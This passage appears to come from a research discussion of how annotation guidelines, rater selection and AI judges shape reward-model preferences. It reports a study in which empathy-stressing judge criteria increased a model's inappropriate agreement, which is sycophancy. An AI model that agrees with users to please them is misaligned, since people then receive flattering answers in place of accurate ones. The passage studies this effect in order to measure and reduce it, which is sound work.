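Guidelines can also move the peak by changing how much weight annotators give to agreement and to fairness. If the guidelines are strict, annotators may rely so little on their own views that the ratings mostly measure how they interpret the guidelines.

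How a developer selects annotators can matter even more. According to Chen and colleagues, the project behind the text summaries kept only workers who agreed often enough with the researchers' choices. If a developer did this on the car question and the reference choice was the answer at +2, it would drop the raters at −2. Without any rater changing her mind, the share choosing +2 over the neutral answer would rise from 65% to 98%.

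Some developers rely less on human ratings and have an AI judge apply the guidelines. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose criteria either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, which they picked because they seemed likely to favour agreement. Emphasising these values rather than suppressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points.

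A vignette study therefore shows reasonably well what people reward when they judge freely, but it is a poor guide to how much of that preference will reach a reward model. To measure this, a developer can mix the ladder's texts into ordinary annotation work, with the usual guidelines and pay, and compare choices on the critical pairs with those in the vignette study. The texts need the same controls in both settings, since annotators may also reward an assertive manner, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study seemed to do. The comparison also needs to include annotators who failed the agreement checks, or it will miss the effect of removing them.
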